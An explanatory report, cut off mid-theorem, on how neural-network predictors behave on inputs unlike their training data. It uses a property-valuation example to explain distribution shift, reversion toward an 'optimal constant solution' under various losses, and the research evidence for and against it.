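# How machine-learning predictors behave on inputs unlike their training data, and why they often return safe-looking answers

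## Predictors, training data and unfamiliar inputs

A machine-learning predictor is a program that takes recorded facts about a case and produces a number or a label, using a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. Lenders use predictors to estimate whether a borrower will repay, clinics use them to estimate whether a patient has a disease, and property websites use them to estimate a home's sale price. A predictor serves as decision support when a person or organisation consults its output before deciding what to do.

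How well a predictor works depends on how closely new cases resemble its training data, and the output often doesn't show how close the resemblance is. Suppose a firm fits an automated valuation model (software that estimates a property's market value from data) to several thousand sales of family houses in one town. A lender then enters a converted grain mill with nine bathrooms. The software returns $310,000, an ordinary price for the town, in the same format it uses for a three-bedroom house and with no warning. Many such tools are neural networks, predictors built from layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that a network performs the same operation on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it answers both with the same fluency.

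Statistical decision support predates the electronic computer. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes a parole score that the sociologist Ernest Burgess built in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one committed another crime; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Later comparisons mostly favoured formulas of this sort over expert judgement. In one review of 136 predictions that Recht cites, the formula did clearly better in 46 percent and the experts in under 6 percent, with the rest roughly level. Recht attributes this to how researchers score both sides, which is on average performance. A rule that does well on average over past cases will also do well on average over future ones if the future resembles the past. That record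 is weak evidence about how the rule will do on a single case unlike any in the past.

### Fitting and testing

*Ames, Iowa* (De Cock, 2011) presents data on 2,930 home sales from 2006 to 2010, with 80 variables for each. A sale can serve as a training example, which pairs inputs x, such as floor area, lot size, year of construction and neighbourhood, with an outcome y, here the price. A predictor for these sales is a function f that takes x and returns a predicted price f(x). Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called weights.

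To choose, the computer needs a way to score errors. The loss L is the formula that does this. With squared error, L = (f(x) − y)², so a $20,000 miss costs four times as much as a $10,000 miss, whether the prediction was too high or too low. Training searches for the weights that make the average loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

average training loss = (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N

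Every term in that sum corresponds to a home in the file, so training constrains the function's outputs for other homes only indirectly.

A flexible predictor can score well on its own training examples by memorising them, so developers test it on cases they held back. In De Cock's class, students fit a model to one part of a housing file, and De Cock grades the model on the other part. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the empirical error, which is the average error on the held-out cases, from the expected error, which is the average over an unlimited supply of new cases from the same population. The developer wants to know the expected error. They say the empirical error is a valid estimate of it if the held-out cases played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

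### What a good test score leaves open

De Cock's file also shows how a test can miss a whole class of homes. Five of the 2,930 sales are unusual. Three are partial sales whose prices probably do not reflect market value, and the other two are very large houses that sold for roughly appropriate prices. De Cock recommends that teachers remove every house above 4,000 square feet, which excludes all five. This is sensible for a class exercise, but it leaves no house that large in either the training or the test part of a random split.

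Suppose two models agree on every house up to 4,000 square feet. Beyond that, model A keeps adding $100 for each extra square foot, and model B adds nothing. Their test scores are identical, but their valuations of a 7,000-square-foot house differ by $300,000. Putting the unusual sales back into the data would barely help us choose between the models. A test set of one home in five would hold 586 homes and, on average, one of the five unusual ones. A $300,000 error on that home would raise the mean absolute error by about $500.

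Real training procedures produce such pairs of models without anyone constructing them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that one procedure can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives practical examples. A face detector did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face filled the picture, because the training set had none. A start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would also have done well on held-out samples from the same groups.

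Nickel (2024) points out in *Epistemic limits of passive data collection in complex social systems* that developers infer a model's error on new cases from test results rather than measuring it. The inference is sound when they control the data collection and draw test cases from the population on which they will use the model. Nickel proves that, without strong further assumptions, it fails for most of the domain in settings such as recommender systems, where developers take whatever records a social system produces and popular items account for most of them. Property sales are not among Nickel's examples, but a sales file records only the homes that owners chose to sell, so it is not a sample of the homes a lender will ask about.

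### Out-of-distribution inputs and the kinds of shift

The training distribution is the range and mix of cases from which a model's training examples came. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a case that would be very unlikely under that distribution, like the grain mill. The term describes a single case. Covariate shift describes a whole stream of cases: the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.)

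Covariate shift can be harmless. If a town's sales move from mostly two-bedroom to mostly three-bedroom homes, and the training data includes plenty of both, none of the homes is unfamiliar. *Progression* (2024), a paper on extrapolation in regression, notes that larger shifts bring in more cases from outside the training data.

The standard correction for covariate shift, described in Dive into Deep Learning, weights each training example by p_new(x) / p_train(x), the probability of that input in the new stream divided by its probability in the old one, and then retrains the model. This makes the three-bedroom homes in the file count for more. It cannot supply a price for a home the file lacks, because where p_train(x) is zero, the weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to. The boundary between the mild and the severe case is therefore exactly where p_train(x) becomes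 zero.

Two other kinds of shift are easy to confuse with this one. The table follows the definitions in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which calls label shift "prior probability shift".

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | which inputs occur, p(x) | the outcome to expect for a given input, p(y given x) | a valuation firm expands from town houses to lakeside villas |
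| Label shift | how often each outcome occurs, p(y) | the inputs that go with each outcome, p(x given y) | a disease becomes more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | the outcome to expect for a given input, p(y given x) | which inputs occur, p(x) | the same houses sell for a third less after a market crash |

The crash changes house prices without changing the model's inputs. A house that sold last year has the same floor area and number of bedrooms this year, so it still resembles the training data, but the model's valuation is far too high. A check of the inputs alone cannot detect this. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. It concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

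Covariate shift is one such assumption, and research on unfamiliar inputs usually adopts it. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) assume that the test inputs come from a new distribution but the true labels follow the same rule as before. This lets them attribute a change in the predictions to the unfamiliarity of the inputs. In a real housing market, the inputs and the rule can change together, since a crash alters both what a given home sells for and which homes come up for sale.

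### Three kinds of unfamiliar case

The simplest kind of unfamiliar input has a value outside the training range, such as a 7,000-square-foot house when the largest in the training data has 4,000. Flexible methods such as neural networks predict well inside that range, but according to *Progression* the classical guarantees for them break down outside it. In insurance and fire-risk models based on climate data, practitioners often assume that the outcome stays constant above the largest training observation, or they exclude such cases. These inputs are easy to detect by comparing each variable with its smallest and largest training values.

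That comparison misses new combinations of ordinary values. A file may contain many 900-square-foot homes and many four-bathroom homes, but no home that is both. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies the case where every training example varies only one factor and the test cases vary several together. Drug researchers face this problem when they have measured each drug alone and want to predict the effect of a pair.

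*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) cites King and Zeng's definition of extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training points. But the hull can include large areas with no training data. If the data contains only cottages of about 1,000 square feet and villas of about 4,000, a house of 2,500 square feet lies inside the hull even though no comparable sale is close to it. The paper therefore proposes to count a prediction as extrapolation wherever training cases are sparse. Under this definition, familiarity is a matter of degree, and some training cases are themselves in sparse regions, as the two large houses in Ames were.

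In the remaining kind of unfamiliar case, the inputs can look entirely normal because no input variable records the unusual fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book is the subject of Recht's paper, gave the classic example. An actuarial table puts the chance that a certain professor goes to the cinema on a Friday at 90 percent, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg lowers the estimate to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90 percent because it doesn't record injuries. In home valuation, the unrecorded fact might be a cracked foundation or a hand-carved staircase. Zillow's *The Zestimate Home Value Explained* (2015), an account of the property website's own price estimate, warned that homes in luxury markets have many custom features that the model did not account for.

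A larger training set with the same variables does not remove this problem. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who observes both x and another fact u, while the algorithm receives only x. No learning algorithm can predict from x the part of the outcome that depends on u alone. The paper adds that the expert may be less accurate than the algorithm overall and still have information that the algorithm lacks. Strictly, a house with a cracked foundation need not be an OOD input if its recorded values are common. The model prices it like a sound house with the same values, and a measure of how unusual the input is will not flag it.

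### Two pictures of failure

Researchers have described what neural networks do with unfamiliar inputs in two quite different ways.

On the older view, predictors give erratic and overconfident answers to unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier returns a probability for each class, and researchers treat the largest as its confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people could not recognise but that well-performing networks labelled with 99.99 percent confidence. One network classed white-noise static as a lion. The researchers found these images by altering them step by step to raise the network's confidence. Their result proves that such inputs exist, but not how often unfamiliar inputs that nobody designed to fool a network have the same effect.

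*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large family of networks and under a mild condition, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100 percent as almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor. The theorem does not directly cover images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a maximum.

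The newer view is that predictions drift toward one constant answer. Kang and colleagues observed that as inputs became less like the training data, their networks' outputs grew more similar to one another and moved toward the fallback value (this report's term for the single prediction with the lowest average training loss if the model ignores the input). The claim concerns inputs with many variables, such as images and text. The team found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead the network, and cannot fully explain when the drift occurs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a related result for tabular foundation models, networks that predict from whatever table of examples a user supplies. Under an assumption about how such a network weighs the examples, it gives the same prediction for all queries far enough from them.

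An erratic model might give the lender a value of $40 million for the grain mill, and somebody would probably telephone the firm. A model that drifts toward a constant would return something like $310,000. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant answer more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible mid-range figure arouses less suspicion than a wild one.

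## The fallback value, and the experiments that found it

A network that drifts toward one constant must end up near some particular number. Suppose a valuer has to quote a single price for every home in town without seeing any of them, and the firm scores that quote against its N past sales, using the loss L that it also uses in training. The best quote is the constant c with the smallest average loss:

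fallback value = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N

This is the average training loss with c in place of the model's prediction f(xᵢ). The formula doesn't include the inputs, so the fallback value depends only on the recorded outcomes and the loss. Two firms with the same sales file can have different fallback values if they train with different losses. Kang and colleagues call the fallback value the optimal constant solution (OCS). It is optimal only in that no other constant does better on the training data.

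### The constant under five losses

Take ten sales, in thousands of dollars: 210, 240, 260, 280, 300, 320, 340, 380, 450 and 720.

With squared error, the average loss of a constant prediction c is (1/N) Σ (c − yᵢ)². Its slope is (2/N) Σ (c − yᵢ), which is zero when c equals the mean of the outcomes. The ten prices add up to 3,500, so their mean, the fallback value, is 350. Seven of the ten homes sold for less than that, because the 720 sale pulls the mean up. The average squared error is 19,600 at 350 and 19,600 + (c − 350)² at any other constant c.

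The median minimizes the average absolute error, L = |c − y|. Raising the quote by one dollar adds a dollar of error for every home that sold for less and removes a dollar for every home that sold for more. The average error therefore keeps falling until as many sales lie below the quote as above it. With ten sales, any quote from 300 to 320 has an average error of 92, and by convention the median is the midpoint, 310. A quote of 350 has an average error of 100.

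A firm that cares about percentage errors may train on the logarithm of the price, using the loss L = (log c − log y)². The squared-error derivation then applies to the logs, so the best log c is the average of the log prices. Exponentiating gives c = (y₁ × y₂ × … × y_N)^(1/N), the geometric mean, which is about 329 here.

An expensive outlier changes the three constants by very different amounts. If the 720 home had sold for 1,720, the mean would rise to 450, as high as the next most expensive sale in the file. The geometric mean would rise to about 359, and the median would stay at 310.

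Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. Suppose a model sorts the ten homes into price bands: four sold for under 300, four for 300 to 399, and two for 400 or more. It outputs a probability p_k for each band k, and its loss on a home is −log p_k for the band the home actually fell in. Let q_k be the share of training homes in band k. A constant forecast then has an average loss of −Σ q_k log p_k, summed over the bands. That exceeds the loss of forecasting the shares themselves by

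Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every p_k equals q_k. So the fallback value is the set of class frequencies, which are 40, 40 and 20 percent. Using natural logarithms, its average loss is 1.05, compared with 1.84 for a constant forecast of 90 percent for the middle band and 5 percent for each of the others.

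Some regression networks output a bell curve instead of a single price, with a predicted mean μ and a predicted standard deviation σ. They train with the Gaussian likelihood loss, which up to constants is

L = log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

A narrow curve makes the first term small but makes the second very large when the prediction misses. For a constant prediction, the best μ is the mean of the outcomes, whatever σ is. Write v for the variance σ² and S for the mean squared deviation of the outcomes from their mean. The average loss is then log v + S/v. Its slope, 1/v − S/v², is zero at v = S. For the ten sales, the best variance is therefore 19,600 and the best standard deviation is 140. The appendix of Kang and colleagues gives the mean squared deviation as the formula for σ, but it is the formula for σ². Used as printed, it would give these homes a standard deviation of $19.6 million.

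| Training loss | Fallback value | For the ten sales ($ thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | mean | 350 |
| Absolute error | median | 310 |
| Squared error on log price | geometric mean | about 329 |
| Cross-entropy over price bands | class frequencies | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Gaussian likelihood | mean, with variance equal to the mean squared deviation | 350, standard deviation 140 |

A user can see that the last two answers are vague, because the class frequencies spread the probability over several bands and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 140 is far wider than a useful valuation of a familiar house would be. The other three losses give only a price. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that predictions trained with squared error include no explicit indication of uncertainty.

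Kang and colleagues first presented the finding at a workshop, under the title *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. When they published it at the ICLR 2024 conference, they changed "Cautiously" to "Predictably". The newer title fits the squared-error case better, since quoting $350,000 for an unseen home is not cautious.

### Networks learn the constant early

Networks can also produce the fallback value on ordinary inputs, early in training. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, followed networks from the start of training on a task with nested categories. At first the outputs changed in the same way for every input, until they nearly matched the average training label. The networks began to tell the inputs apart only later.

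The team observed this in convolutional networks, a common design for images, using pictures of digits, objects and faces. They also proved that it must happen in a simplified network with bias terms (learned constants that a layer adds whatever the input is) but no nonlinear steps. Human volunteers who practised the category task over three days showed the same early pattern. The team measured this by how often the volunteers correctly rejected wrong labels.

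All of this concerns networks that are still training, on familiar inputs. It makes the constant a plausible output for a network to return to, but it doesn't show whether a fully trained network does so on unfamiliar inputs.

### How Kang and colleagues tested for reversion

As Kang and colleagues note, Hendrycks and Gimpel found in 2016 that image classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD inputs. This is consistent with predictions drifting toward the class frequencies in the training data, since those frequencies are usually a low-confidence forecast. Kang and colleagues proposed that this drift, which they call reversion, also occurs with other loss functions.

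The opening demonstration used pictures of the handwritten digit 6, rotated further and further, and photographs of cars with increasing amounts of noise. The average prediction moved toward the constant as the distortion grew. The main experiments used eight training datasets.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | the same kinds of photograph with artificial corruptions of rising intensity |
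| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | artistic renditions of the same classes, and separately sketches |
| OfficeHome, product images of furniture | photographs, clip art and artworks |
| BREEDS living-17 and non-living-26 (two datasets) | the same classes, but different subclasses |
| Amazon product reviews | reviews by other users |
| SkinLesionPixels, images of skin lesions | images of patients from other countries |
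| UTKFace, photographs of faces with ages | blurred photographs |

The image models were convolutional networks of the ResNet and VGG families. The review model was DistilBERT, a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For the skin-lesion and face datasets, where the outcome is a number, the team used the Gaussian loss. For the others, they trained one set of models with cross-entropy and another with squared error. The squared-error models predicted a reward for choosing each label and for declining to choose, and the team also used these models in an experiment on abstention. They trained each model five times to see how much the results varied between runs.

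To measure how unfamiliar a dataset was, the researchers trained a second, simpler classifier to tell it from the training data. The OOD score is the average probability of "new" that this classifier assigns to examples in the new dataset. The classifier trains on equal numbers of old and new examples, so a score of 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly. For images, the classifier was linear and used features from an existing ImageNet network, and for reviews it was another DistilBERT.

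They then measured how far the predictions were from the fallback value. For the squared-error models, they used the average squared difference. For the other two losses, they used the KL divergence of the predicted distribution from the fallback distribution, averaged over the dataset. In the price-band example, a forecast of 90 percent for the middle band and 5 percent for each of the others has a distance of 0.56 from the class frequencies. A less confident forecast of 35, 50 and 15 percent has a distance of 0.02.

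Datasets with higher OOD scores had predictions closer to the fallback value. This trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and kinds of shift. Each point in the comparison is an average over a whole dataset, so the prediction for any single input may still be far from the fallback value.

### Do the outputs merely shrink?

The classification results may have a simpler explanation, which is that unfamiliar inputs produce weak signals and all the classifier's raw scores shrink toward zero. A classifier converts the raw score s_k for each class into a probability with the softmax formula, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j), so shrinking the scores to zero would make the probabilities equal. In a dataset with equally common classes, such as CIFAR-10, equal probabilities match the class frequencies, so shrinking scores would produce the same predictions as reversion to those frequencies.

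The Gaussian models distinguish the two accounts. If their outputs shrank toward zero, the predicted spread would shrink too, and the model would appear more certain about less familiar inputs. Suppose a network values a familiar house at 300 with a standard deviation of 20. Halving both outputs gives 150 and 10. Moving both halfway to the fallback value of the ten sales gives 325 and 80. Kang and colleagues observed that the predicted variance rose as the inputs became less familiar, which contradicts the shrinking account.

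This argument works if the network outputs σ directly, but it can fail if the network outputs log σ², because an output that shrinks to zero then gives σ = 1. If the developer has rescaled the outcomes to a standard deviation of 1, that is also the fallback spread, so a rising variance would not distinguish the two accounts.

Unequal class frequencies provide a cleaner test, because shrinking scores would still lead to equal probabilities. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B, a language model. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further, on a narrower task) to answer multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the correct answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the correct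 answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached equal probabilities for all four letters. The second model's predictions approached 50 percent B and 50 percent C, which shrinking scores cannot explain.

The second result also shows that the model moved toward the best constant for the unfamiliar questions alone, not the one for the whole fine-tuning set. A and D were correct some of the time over the whole set, so its best constant would have given them some probability. The team's explanation is that the model's earlier training already helps it with the familiar questions, while on the unfamiliar ones it can reduce the loss only by learning what sort of answer they tend to have.

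A further experiment with trivia questions supports this. When the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions were labeled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of questions had that label but were chosen regardless of familiarity, how often the model gave the answer did not depend on the test question's familiarity.

"Unfamiliar" has a narrower meaning here than in the image experiments. The test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, and the team scored each question's unfamiliarity by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. Still, any model that builds on earlier training may fall back to a constant other than the average outcome in its latest training data.

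### Two exceptions

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the fallback value. In one, they created adversarial images by altering a handwritten-digit classifier's test images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered images had a higher OOD score than the originals, but the predictions for them were further from the class frequencies.

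The other exception occurred without an adversary. When the team blurred the photographs given to a model that estimated people's ages, its predictions moved toward the fallback value, consistent with the general claim. When they added impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture, the predicted ages rose, moving further from the fallback value as the noise increased. The team is not sure why, but guesses that the model had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, so a noisy photograph resembled a very old face.

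If that guess is right, it matters a good deal for valuation, because an unfamiliar input can strengthen a signal the model relies on. The grain mill has nine bathrooms, and a model that has learned to add value for each bathroom could give the mill a very high price rather than an average one.

### Weak points in the evidence

The Amazon result deserves less weight than the others. To amplify the difference between old and new reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this filter alone would tend to bring the average prediction closer to the class frequencies. Amazon is also the only text dataset in the study, and DistilBERT is the only transformer, so the paper's evidence that reversion extends to text and transformers comes from one filtered test set.

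The OOD score has problems too, as the team acknowledges. It can be high for inputs that the model handles well. Suppose a valuation model was trained on several thousand home sales, including 300 brick bungalows, and the new dataset consists entirely of brick bungalows. The score will be high because a classifier can easily learn that bungalows are far more common in the new data, even though the valuation model was trained on plenty of them. The score also cannot rise above 1, so once the classifier separates the two datasets perfectly, an even stranger dataset would get the same score.

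Kang and colleagues add that the distance to the fallback value is informative only when the datasets have similar distributions of outcomes. A perfect model would return the true price of every home. Over the ten sales, its predictions would have an average squared distance of 19,600 from the fallback value of 350. Over three new homes worth 340, 350 and 360, the average would be 67. The second set of predictions is much closer to the fallback value only because the new homes are ordinary in price. The opposite can happen with lakeside villas. If they are worth more than the town houses in the training data, their higher prices could hide a partial drift toward the fallback value.

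### Later evidence, for and against

Few studies have directly replicated the finding. The relevant studies from 2025 and 2026 were mostly designed to test something else, and they support the finding more strongly for classifiers than for regression networks.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) start from the observation that classifiers' outputs are less certain on OOD inputs. They prove that, under conditions that arise late in training, this is equivalent to a geometric property of the network's inner representations. *GOTabPFN* (2026) reports a small test of a tabular foundation model on a dataset called Colon. The model's average confidence was 97 percent on real rows, 81 percent on random noise, and about 80 percent when the researchers shuffled the values within each column. On blank rows, where every feature had the same constant value, confidence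 fell only to 88 percent, even though a forecast from class frequencies would be most appropriate there because the rows contain no information about the case.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing the regression claim. Its transformer reads 40 examples of a function with ten input variables, then predicts its value at a new point. As the researchers moved the new point further outside the training range, along each variable in both directions, the predictions levelled off at finite values. When they tripled the scale of the inputs, the normalised error rose from 0.23 to 0.77, and at larger scales it stayed close to the error of always answering zero. This supports the idea that predictions level off, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at the fallback value, since a model can have the same average error as a constant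 without returning that constant.

*When to Trust a PFN* shows, under two assumptions, that a tabular foundation model gives the same prediction for all sufficiently distant queries. The first is that the network has a single attention layer, the component that decides how much weight each example gets, while real models have several. The second is that the new data has almost no overlap with the old. The paper describes this constant prediction as the limit of a trend, not as a description of any particular experiment.

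At moderate distances from the training data, however, one of those models followed the trend instead of returning to its fallback value. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 on tables built from families of school mathematics problems, with some targets beyond the training range. The model's median R² on those targets was 0.76, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always answering the mean of the test targets. Always answering the largest training value scored −1.67, and the training mean would have scored lower still, because it is even further from targets above that maximum. The model rarely gave the exact answer, with an accuracy of 7.8 percent.

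Ordinary regression networks can do the same. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), models learned to predict the heating load of buildings with at most 25 percent glazing, then made predictions for buildings with 40 percent. Heating load rises with glazing. An ensemble of neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian process, a statistical method with a built-in return to the average, turned back toward it and predicted 21.9.

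*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) found that the predicted spread is no more dependable. On problems with one input variable, networks that output both a mean and a variance extended the trend beyond the training data with high confidence, and the paper states that nothing guarantees uncertainty will rise there. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) gives a possible reason. A network's inner layers can lose the distinctions between inputs without the predicted uncertainty rising to match, especially when the network computes the mean and the spread separately. The rising variance that Kang and colleagues saw in their image models is therefore not a general property of the Gaussian loss.

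Ziomek and colleagues respond by adding the reversion themselves. Their method leaves the trained network alone and mixes its predicted distribution with a fallback distribution that the user chooses:

p(y given x) = T(x) × p_model(y given x) + (1 − T(x)) × p_fallback(y)

The weight T(x) falls toward zero as the input gets further from the training data, so the combined prediction must approach the fallback. By default, the fallback is a bell curve with the mean and variance of the network's predictions on its training examples. A user who knows more about unfamiliar cases can choose a different fallback. The method would be of little use if networks reliably reverted without it.

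Rocha and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences between the settings. Softmax probabilities are bounded, many networks have normalisation layers that limit their internal signals, and with many input variables the influence of a distant input tends to fade. A regression network with few inputs and no normalisation has none of these limits, so its output diverges.

Property valuation is closer to the second setting. De Cock's Ames file has 80 variables per sale, whereas even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. A predicted price also has no natural upper limit. Kang and colleagues tested reversion on eight datasets, none of which was a table of recorded facts like De Cock's, so their results do not establish that a neural network trained on such a file would value the grain mill near the town's average.

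## Why the input's influence fades inside a neural network

According to Kang and colleagues, reversion happens because the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens as it passes through the network's layers, until the output depends mostly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input. Training tends to set those constants so that they produce something close to the fallback value on their own.

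### One layer, step by step

A layer receives a representation, the list of numbers that the previous layer computed from the input. Call it φ. The layer multiplies φ by a table of weights W, adds a list of bias terms b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each result:

next representation = σ(Wφ + b)

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias terms are the same for every home, so the input can affect the result only through Wφ.

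The size of Wφ depends on the direction of φ as well as its length. Suppose φ has two numbers and W has a single row, (1, 0), so Wφ equals the first number. A familiar large home with φ = (2, 0) produces a signal of 2. An unfamiliar large home with φ = (0.2, 1.99) produces a signal of only 0.2. Both versions of φ have a length of about 2, since √(0.2² + 1.99²) ≈ 2, but only a tenth of the second one's length lies along the direction of W's row.

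Now let this be the last layer, and let it convert the signal z into a price in thousands of dollars, with no further nonlinear step:

price = 350 + 100z

The network predicts 350 + 200 = 550 for the familiar home and 350 + 20 = 370 for the unfamiliar one, even if the unfamiliar one is worth 900. The bias term, 350, is the mean of the ten sales in the previous section, so it is the fallback value under squared error.

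Training makes the weights selective in this way. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a row of W by a weighted sum of the training examples' representations. If no training home's representation has a component along a given direction, no step changes the weights along it. Many developers also use weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights toward zero and gradually removes the random initial weight along that direction. Without the penalty, that random weight stays, and an unfamiliar signal could get through in scrambled form.

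Weight decay does not seem essential, though. Kang and colleagues trained their face-age model without it, and blurring the photographs still shrank the representation in the layer they measured.

This account covers inputs with an unfamiliar direction, but inputs that are unfamiliar only in size behave differently. For a mansion with φ = (4, 0), the vector φ points the same way as the familiar large home's but is twice as long, so z is 4 and the price is 750. A 7,000-square-foot house that otherwise resembles the large houses in the training data could therefore produce a stronger signal than any of them.

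### Three measurements in trained networks

Kang and colleagues looked for this process in a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits and a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. As before, they rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs.

They began with signal size. For each layer they computed

average of ‖Wφ‖² on distorted inputs / average of ‖Wφ‖² on familiar inputs

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers. For the two homes above, the ratio would be 0.2² / 2² = 0.01. In the later layers of both networks, the ratio fell consistently as the distortion increased, and it fell further the deeper the layer.

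To find out why, they measured how much of the representation lay in the directions that the next weights amplify most. Linear algebra supplies these directions, which are called the top singular vectors of W. If V is a table with these vectors as its columns, the share is

‖VVᵀφ‖² / ‖φ‖²

The share would be 100 percent for the familiar home above and 1 percent for the unfamiliar one. In the trained networks, the share fell as the distortion increased, as the account predicts.

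Finally, to measure the effect of the constants, the team set Wφ to zero at one of the last layers, leaving only σ(b), and ran the rest of the network from there. The output closely matched the fallback value in models trained with either cross-entropy or squared error.

The squared-error match is stronger evidence than the cross-entropy match, because the classes are about equally common and a cross-entropy model with bias terms of zero would also roughly match their frequencies. In the squared-error models, the reward for a label was +1 if it was right and −4 if it was wrong. With ten equally common classes, a given label is right for one image in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which bias terms of zero would not produce.

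The same patterns appeared in a larger network, a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

The team also tested normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals to a standard size and so might undo the shrinking. They trained three versions each of the digit network and an older image network called AlexNet: one with batch normalisation, which uses averages over many examples, one with layer normalisation, which uses only the example at hand, and one with neither. All the versions showed similar trends, probably partly because rescaling a representation does little to change its direction. If φ = (0.2, 1.99) is doubled, 1 percent of its squared length still lies in the direction that matters. Rocha and colleagues list normalisation among the reasons that some networks converge to a constant, but these image networks showed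 the trend even without it.

Consistent with the account, the signal was also larger in the two cases where predictions had moved away from the fallback value. The adversarial digits had larger representations than the originals at every layer, and impulse noise enlarged the representation in the face-age model.

These results are consistent with each other, but setting the signal to zero shows only what the network would return if the input had no influence. On real unfamiliar inputs the signal shrinks without vanishing, and how close the prediction gets to the constant depends on how much signal is left.

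### What the three theoretical results establish

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically. It has L layers, ReLU steps and no bias terms:

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W_1 x))

Each training example has an input x of length at most 1 and a label y of +1 or −1, such as +1 for "sold within a month" and −1 for "did not". The predicted label is the sign of f(x), and the loss is exponential, exp(−y f(x)). Training uses gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

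The theory covers only inputs up to a limited length. In a ReLU network without bias terms, making an input vector ten times as long makes the output ten times as large, so signals can grow without limit as inputs get larger.

**Proposition 4.1** concerns familiar inputs. Suppose the network classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least γ, meaning yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ γ, and no layer can lengthen a signal by more than a factor of C₀^(1/L). Write f_j(x) for the representation after layer j. Then, with high probability over the choice of training examples,

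average ‖f_j(x)‖ on familiar inputs ≥ (1/C₀)(γ − error)

and the error shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The reasoning runs backwards from the output. If the output has size 1 and the layers after j can multiply a signal by at most 4 in total, the representation at layer j must have a length of at least 0.25. Familiar inputs therefore keep a substantial signal all the way through.

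**Theorem 4.1** concerns unfamiliar inputs. It assumes that a smaller network could already fit the training data with a margin of 1, and that the developer trains a deeper and wider one. Each layer j of the trained network then has a single special direction. Let A_j be the operation that keeps only the part of a representation along that direction. If, at any layer, the average of ‖A_j f_j(x)‖ on unfamiliar inputs is at most ε, then, up to constant factors,

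average |f(x)| on unfamiliar inputs ≤ C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L))

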